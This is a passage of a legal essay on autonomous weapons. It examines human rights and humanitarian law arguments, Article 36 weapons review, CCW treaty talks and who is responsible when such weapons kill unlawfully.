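The 2021 question makes it hard to condemn these weapons, because anyone who thinks that machines might sometimes spare civilians has to answer no. But a weapon may be unlawful to use even if it is not certain to cause harm.

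In General Comment No. 36, the Human Rights Committee said that autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It said that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, until someone has shown that using them would comply with the right to life and the rest of international law.

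In *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* (2024), Yuval Shany reads this as a moratorium and a call for extra caution rather than an outright ban. He and Heyns both sat on the Committee when it adopted the comment. On this reading, a state that cannot tell whether its weapon is good or bad for the right to life should not deploy it. So even if the answer to the 2021 question is no, the weapon has to stay out of service until someone resolves the doubt.

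The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had called for a stricter standard in 2015, in a general comment that Heyns helped to draft. It said states should envisage using new weapons technologies in hostilities only if these technologies *strengthen* protection of the right to life of those affected.

### Can machines target lawfully?

Heyns took a firmer position in his own work. In his 2017 article *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he asks whether machines can target people properly and whether they should have the power to kill at all.

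Casey-Maslen treats a killing in combat as arbitrary if it breaks humanitarian law. He compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave, because soldiers often break the rules too. But he thinks machines should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier.

Distinction is hard for a machine when fighters wear no uniform, because it must tell a fighter from an armed hunter or policeman. It must also recognise someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. Proportionality is harder still, because the military value of a target keeps changing and the legal test relies on ideas such as the judgement of a reasonable commander. Heyns found it difficult to see how anyone could program such ideas into a computer.

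Machines do have the large advantage that they can be put at risk of being shot. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may fire at once. A ground robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first, which would make it easier to follow the legal rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. Heyns accepts that this could save a great many lives over time.

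Shany is more optimistic. He expects machines to eventually make more accurate decisions than soldiers, partly because they do not grow tired or confused. Armies could then adopt stricter rules than the law requires, such as double-checking each target or accepting no civilian casualties. Some lawyers suggest that armies might even have a duty to use the machines. But Shany also cites Marco Sassòli, a humanitarian lawyer, who doubts that such conservative programming would last, since an army that used it would give up a military advantage. This is a serious problem for the humanitarian case for these weapons, which depends on how armies program the machines as well as on what the machines can do.

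Another approach is to limit where a weapon operates, for example by releasing it only in an area without civilians. Heyns replies that the commander who chose the area, rather than the weapon, has then distinguished civilians from combatants. He is right. The attack may still be lawful, but it is poor evidence that machines can judge people.

Human Rights Watch goes further than Heyns on this first question and concludes that autonomous weapons would kill arbitrarily in war as well as in policing. Some of its evidence comes from software that recommends targets to human commanders. For instance, tools that find people through their mobile phones cannot give a phone's precise position or show for certain who has it. But this fault lies in the information and would also mislead a human who relied on it.

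Human Rights Watch concludes more than the evidence shows, which is that machines would have serious difficulty following the law. Its argument about arbitrary killing in war also depends on breaches of humanitarian law, so it would weaken if machines became able to comply. If the 2021 question is about who would be killed, the answer is no, because nobody can yet be certain that autonomy would make things worse.

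### Should machines decide at all?

Heyns argues that a fully autonomous machine should not decide to kill even a lawful target, even if its targeting improves. Following the philosopher Peter Asaro, he says that people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate such authority to a machine. Someone who writes a targeting program decides on deaths in advance and in the abstract.

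He compares this with the mandatory death penalty, which many regard as violating the right to life because it prevents the judge from considering the particular case. He also cites a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of those on board.

These comparisons suit policing better than war. The programmers of the robot at the cordon decided about the man before he arrived, and human rights law requires a reason for killing that man in particular. Heyns himself says that humanitarian law lets commanders target whole categories of people by their status or conduct. A fighter has no general right to individual consideration before an attack, even when the enemy is human.

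Heyns's deeper argument is about dignity. A machine reduces its target to data, he says, and the target cannot appeal to humanity or even hope for mercy. A soldier can decide that an attack is "lawful, but it's awful" and hold fire. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have qualified for a Knight's Cross by shooting down a damaged Allied bomber, but he escorted it to safety.

Heyns concedes that in modern war many targets have no real chance to make such an appeal. An artillery crew, for example, may never see the people it kills. Soldiers can also be cruel, and Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, points out that anyone who counts the lives saved by compassion must also count the civilians whom soldiers kill deliberately.

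Heyns would forbid full autonomy even if machines would save many lives, just as human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives. The comparison is not exact, because a terrorist may kill people if a state refuses to torture a suspect, whereas the state's own army may kill more civilians if it refuses a more accurate weapon.

Heyns does not object to every use of autonomy, however. Suppose an enemy commander is in a building with several civilians. Rather than bomb the building, an army could send in a weapon programmed to find and attack only him, soon after its release. Heyns thinks this could be acceptable, partly because a human has chosen the target. But he would give up even this weapon if the risk of misuse elsewhere were too great, as states have done with anti-personnel mines.

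Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, offer a version of the argument that depends less on emotion. They assume that machines follow humanitarian law better than soldiers do, but still object to them. Humanitarian law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. George Orwell, for example, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not fire at an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers. Autonomous weapons could instead always apply all the force the law permits against every legitimate target.

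This is more convincing than Heyns's claim that death by machine is worse for the victim, because it shows how perfect obedience to the law could lead to more deaths. It also explains why a good record on distinction and proportionality would not be enough.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept two limits to the argument. A large enough reduction in suffering might outweigh the value of human choice, and engineers might build machines that sometimes refrain from using force. For example, Shany suggested in 2024 that programmers could set a weapon never to use lethal force against children. The argument survives both limits, but together they mean that it supports a heavy burden of proof, much like the Committee's, rather than an absolute ban.

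Casey-Maslen's 2012 article gives no example of a requirement that human rights law adds to a killing that humanitarian law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky's legal argument could supply one, the requirement that a person control the decision. They say that humanitarian law does not address human control, so human rights law can act as the *lex specialis* on that point without any conflict between the two. They admit that it is doubtful whether such an obligation exists, since the Committee raised difficult questions without answering them, and that states may not accept it.

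The proposal comes close to outlawing a weapon through human rights law, which Casey-Maslen was careful not to suggest. It can avoid this by regulating who makes the decision to use force rather than the weapon itself. An army could then keep a drone that can choose its own targets, as long as a person controlled its attacks. But requiring human control would effectively ban any weapon designed to attack people faster than anyone could intervene.

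## How can law control autonomous weapons before and after they are used?

A rule about human control has no effect until someone applies it to actual weapons. Each state can do this before a weapon enters service by reviewing whether its forces could use it lawfully. States can also ban the weapon or limit its use by treaty. If the weapon later kills someone unlawfully, courts can try to hold a person, company or state responsible. Casey-Maslen has worked on legal review, disarmament and criminal responsibility, though not always in relation to autonomous weapons.

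### Who must review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law binding on the state.

Because of the word "some", reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. Tests show that it distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions.

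A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's. The duty also covers some software that never fires anything. Buchan argues that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and buildings to attack, are means of warfare even though humans make the final decisions. (Israel has not joined the Protocol, so this is a point about what the duty covers and not an accusation that Israel broke it.)

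More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States is not. In 2012 Casey-Maslen argued that states outside the Protocol ought to review their weapons too. Customary law, which binds every state, forbids indiscriminate weapons and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. He found it hard to see how a state could respect these bans without first assessing whether a weapon's capabilities complied with the law, and was surprised that the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law had not included Article 36. He also thought the general duty to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law arguably supported requiring these reviews.

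Casey-Maslen argued that firing missiles from drones was a new method of warfare, so states should already have examined its legality rigorously. Seventy or more states reportedly had drones of some kind, but none had published an analysis of whether armed drones were legal.

Casey-Maslen's argument is sound, but it supports a narrower duty than Article 36. A state could obey the two customary bans by checking a weapon against them once, shortly before fielding it. Article 36 requires the state to review a weapon from the first study onwards, against all its international obligations. Buchan also thinks the duty to ensure respect requires some review before a weapon enters service. But he agrees with Natalia Jevglevskaja, who reviewed Casey-Maslen's 2014 book, that it is "fallacious" to treat this duty as identical to the one in Article 36.

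State practice gives little support to the claim that the full duty is customary law. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Casey-Maslen points out that the United States reviews them in detail, but it describes this as policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not accept that customary law requires them.

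### Reviewing police weapons

*The review of weapons under international humanitarian law and human rights law* (Casey-Maslen, Corney and Dymond-Bass, 2014), a chapter in a book Casey-Maslen edited, covers weapons review under both bodies of law. Buchan cites it for the point that reviewers must consider human rights law and environmental law as well as humanitarian law. The phrase "any other rule of international law" plainly supports this. But the British organisation Article 36 reported in 2016 that only some states considered human rights law in their reviews.

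A weapon that only the police will use falls outside the article, which is about "warfare". Buchan says a state must review a policing system once it decides the system has a military use. Until then, the state has to look to human rights standards. Principle 3 of the UN Basic Principles on the use of force calls for careful evaluation of "non-lethal incapacitating weapons", to minimise the danger to bystanders, but sets out no procedure. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) later convened an expert group on such weapons, which led to its *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement*.

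Reviewers would test different things depending on which law applies. For a combat robot, they would check whether it can tell a fighter from a civilian. For a police robot, they would have to check whether it meets the law-enforcement standard. A robot could pass the first test and fail the second, so an army that wanted to use the same robot in battle and at checkpoints would need to run both.

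### Software that changes after approval

If reviewers test a rifle thoroughly, they can expect the next thousand rifles of the same design to behave in the same way. Buchan gives several reasons why AI is harder to review:

- Developers cannot always explain why a system acts as it does, so good test results may be "more luck than judgement".
- Incomplete or biased training data may make it behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.
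- A system that keeps learning in service may start to do things that no test covered.
- An enemy can hack it, or fool it by altering a school bus so that it looks like a military transport vehicle.

Buchan would leave technical experts to convince the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict the system to defence or to stable environments, require direct human control at all times, or reject it.

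In the thesis *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Damian Copeland concludes that the review process has to change because the traditional method does not consider the rules on targeting in detail. That omission is tolerable for an ordinary weapon because a soldier applies those rules at the moment of attack. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's task, so someone has to check beforehand that the weapon can do that part lawfully.

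Copeland therefore adds a "functional review", in which reviewers check each of the system's functions against the targeting rules that govern it. He also extends the review over the weapon's whole life. At the start, lawyers tell the designers what the state's obligations are. Before the weapon is used in war, reviewers decide whether it is lawful. Once it is in service, the state monitors whether it stays lawful.

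Buchan rejects continuous review. He thinks an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 only if it changes materially. Software that defends a state's own networks would become new if it were modified to attack an enemy's networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not.

This test works well when engineers make the change. But a learning system may change materially without anyone deciding to modify it, and Buchan's rule would then need something very like Copeland's monitoring for the state to find out. An army could avoid most of the problem by switching off learning before deployment and reviewing each major update, but the weapon would adapt more slowly.

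### Few, secret and inconsistent reviews

In its 2016 paper, the organisation Article 36 argued that national reviews could not be the main answer to autonomous weapons. It counted fewer than thirty states with a known review process. States do not have to publish their reviews, no international body checks them, and there is no agreed standard for conducting them. The organisation found no evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. It also objected that only the states that wanted autonomous weapons would review them, even though the weapons would have effects everywhere.

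States could correct some of these faults. Copeland found no state that had disclosed how it reviews autonomous weapons, but Australia published a guide in 2024 that covers them. The guide provides for review throughout a weapon's life. Governments could also publish the conclusions of their reviews without revealing how a weapon works.

A more serious problem is that no agreed rule says how much human control a weapon needs. Two competent and honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Some lawyers would fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a provision that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Buchan replies that state practice does not support treating the clause as a separate test for weapons. If he is right, better reviews will not settle how much human control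 is enough, and states will have to agree on a rule.

### Treaty talks

In 2012 Casey-Maslen called for "restraints to prevent the further proliferation of drone technology". This call to limit the spread of armed drones has little bearing on whether states should ban autonomy. His 2019 commentary is on the nuclear weapons ban, and the negotiations for that ban, which he attended, show how states might get a treaty on autonomous weapons.

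The 1996 protocol on landmines belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states restrict particular weapons. It tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines without banning them. States that wanted to ban mines, and later cluster munitions, negotiated outside the Convention. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons came from a conference that the UN General Assembly convened, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

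Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Before the CCW's conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The ICRC (2026) had published a working paper in August on what a binding instrument should contain. It warned on 18 November, in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

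On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It did not commit to binding rules, and the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for starting negotiations will pass unmet. Activists blamed Russia, the United States and others.

Autonomous weapons are in limited use. Copeland describes a UN panel's 2021 report that government-affiliated forces in Libya used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against their opponents' convoys. The forces had programmed the drones to attack without a data link to an operator, and Copeland calls this the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon in war. ABC News reports that, according to activists, a few such drones have been deployed in conflict zones but widespread use has not begun.

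There is much more support in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution by 166 votes to three (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions, according to ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. The resolution mentioned a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

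These resolutions are not binding, but a majority of that size could start negotiations outside the CCW. Russia and the United States, which have joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions ban, would probably stay out. A treaty without them would still control what its members make, buy and sell, and would give their reviewers a common rule, but it would have much less effect on the states most likely to build these weapons.

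A ban on autonomy would also be harder to verify than earlier bans. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them. But a drone that needs an operator's approval for every shot may need none after a software update. The organisation Article 36 makes the related point that the problem is a change in human control across many technologies rather than one new kind of weapon.

It therefore calls for a ban on systems that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks. It cites four elements of such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement, with the potential to intervene; and accountability. Most of these depend on how soldiers use a system, which outsiders can rarely observe. A treaty along these lines would resemble humanitarian law as much as disarmament law.

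### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing?

In 2012 Casey-Maslen wondered whether the manufacturer or the programmer would be responsible if a fully autonomous drone killed unlawfully. He thought criminal responsibility might be hard to establish even for drones that people control. He returned to the subject in the 2018 book, where Hilary Stauffer wrote on corporate liability.

The main obstacle is intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The accused must generally either mean to cause a result or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". In the *Lubanga* case (2014), the Court's appeal judges took this to mean virtual certainty. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia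 was less strict in *Galić* (2003), holding that recklessness, but not carelessness, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

Suppose a commander ignores the checklist for Buchan's armed vehicle and sends it at high speed through a village in a storm. It mistakes several civilians for fighters and kills them. The commander took a serious risk but wanted to hit fighters. A court that followed *Galić* might convict him, but under the Rome Statute he would have a good defence unless he knew that civilian deaths were virtually certain.

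The checklist would at least help to prove what he knew. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas covered legal review and accountability in successive sections of their 2014 briefing for the Geneva Academy, and the example shows one practical link between the two. But if the state keeps its review secret, victims and foreign prosecutors may never see the warning.

It would be harder still to convict the programmer. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the programmer may have finished work years earlier, in peacetime. Suppose the programmer knew that the system wrongly identifies one target in a hundred. Over thousands of attacks, some wrongful deaths are virtually certain, but nobody can say in advance which attacks will cause them. A prosecutor would have to argue that knowledge about the whole fleet amounts to intent in a single attack. This argument seems weak, particularly as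 armies also know that some of their soldiers will make mistakes. A programmer who deliberately made the system target civilians would be much easier to convict.

Courts cannot use command responsibility to convict commanders for what an autonomous weapon does, either. The doctrine applies to military commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do.

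The International Criminal Court can try a weapons manufacturer's directors but not the company itself. A British military court in Hamburg set a precedent for convicting a supplier in 1946, when it convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because he knew the SS was using it to kill people. A company that sells an autonomous weapon to an army for lawful use has no such knowledge.

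Civil claims against companies could succeed on less evidence, because a claimant may only need to prove negligence or a defective product. But a US Supreme Court ruling protects the companies that work most closely with the military. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

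A state is easier to hold responsible than an individual. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for breaches where the case demands it. Soldiers who switch on an autonomous weapon act for their state just as soldiers who fire a rifle do, so victims need not prove that any individual had criminal intent. They must still show a breach, which may be difficult if the army tested the weapon properly and made a reasonable mistake. They must also find one of the few courts that will hear a claim against a foreign state for what its forces did in war.
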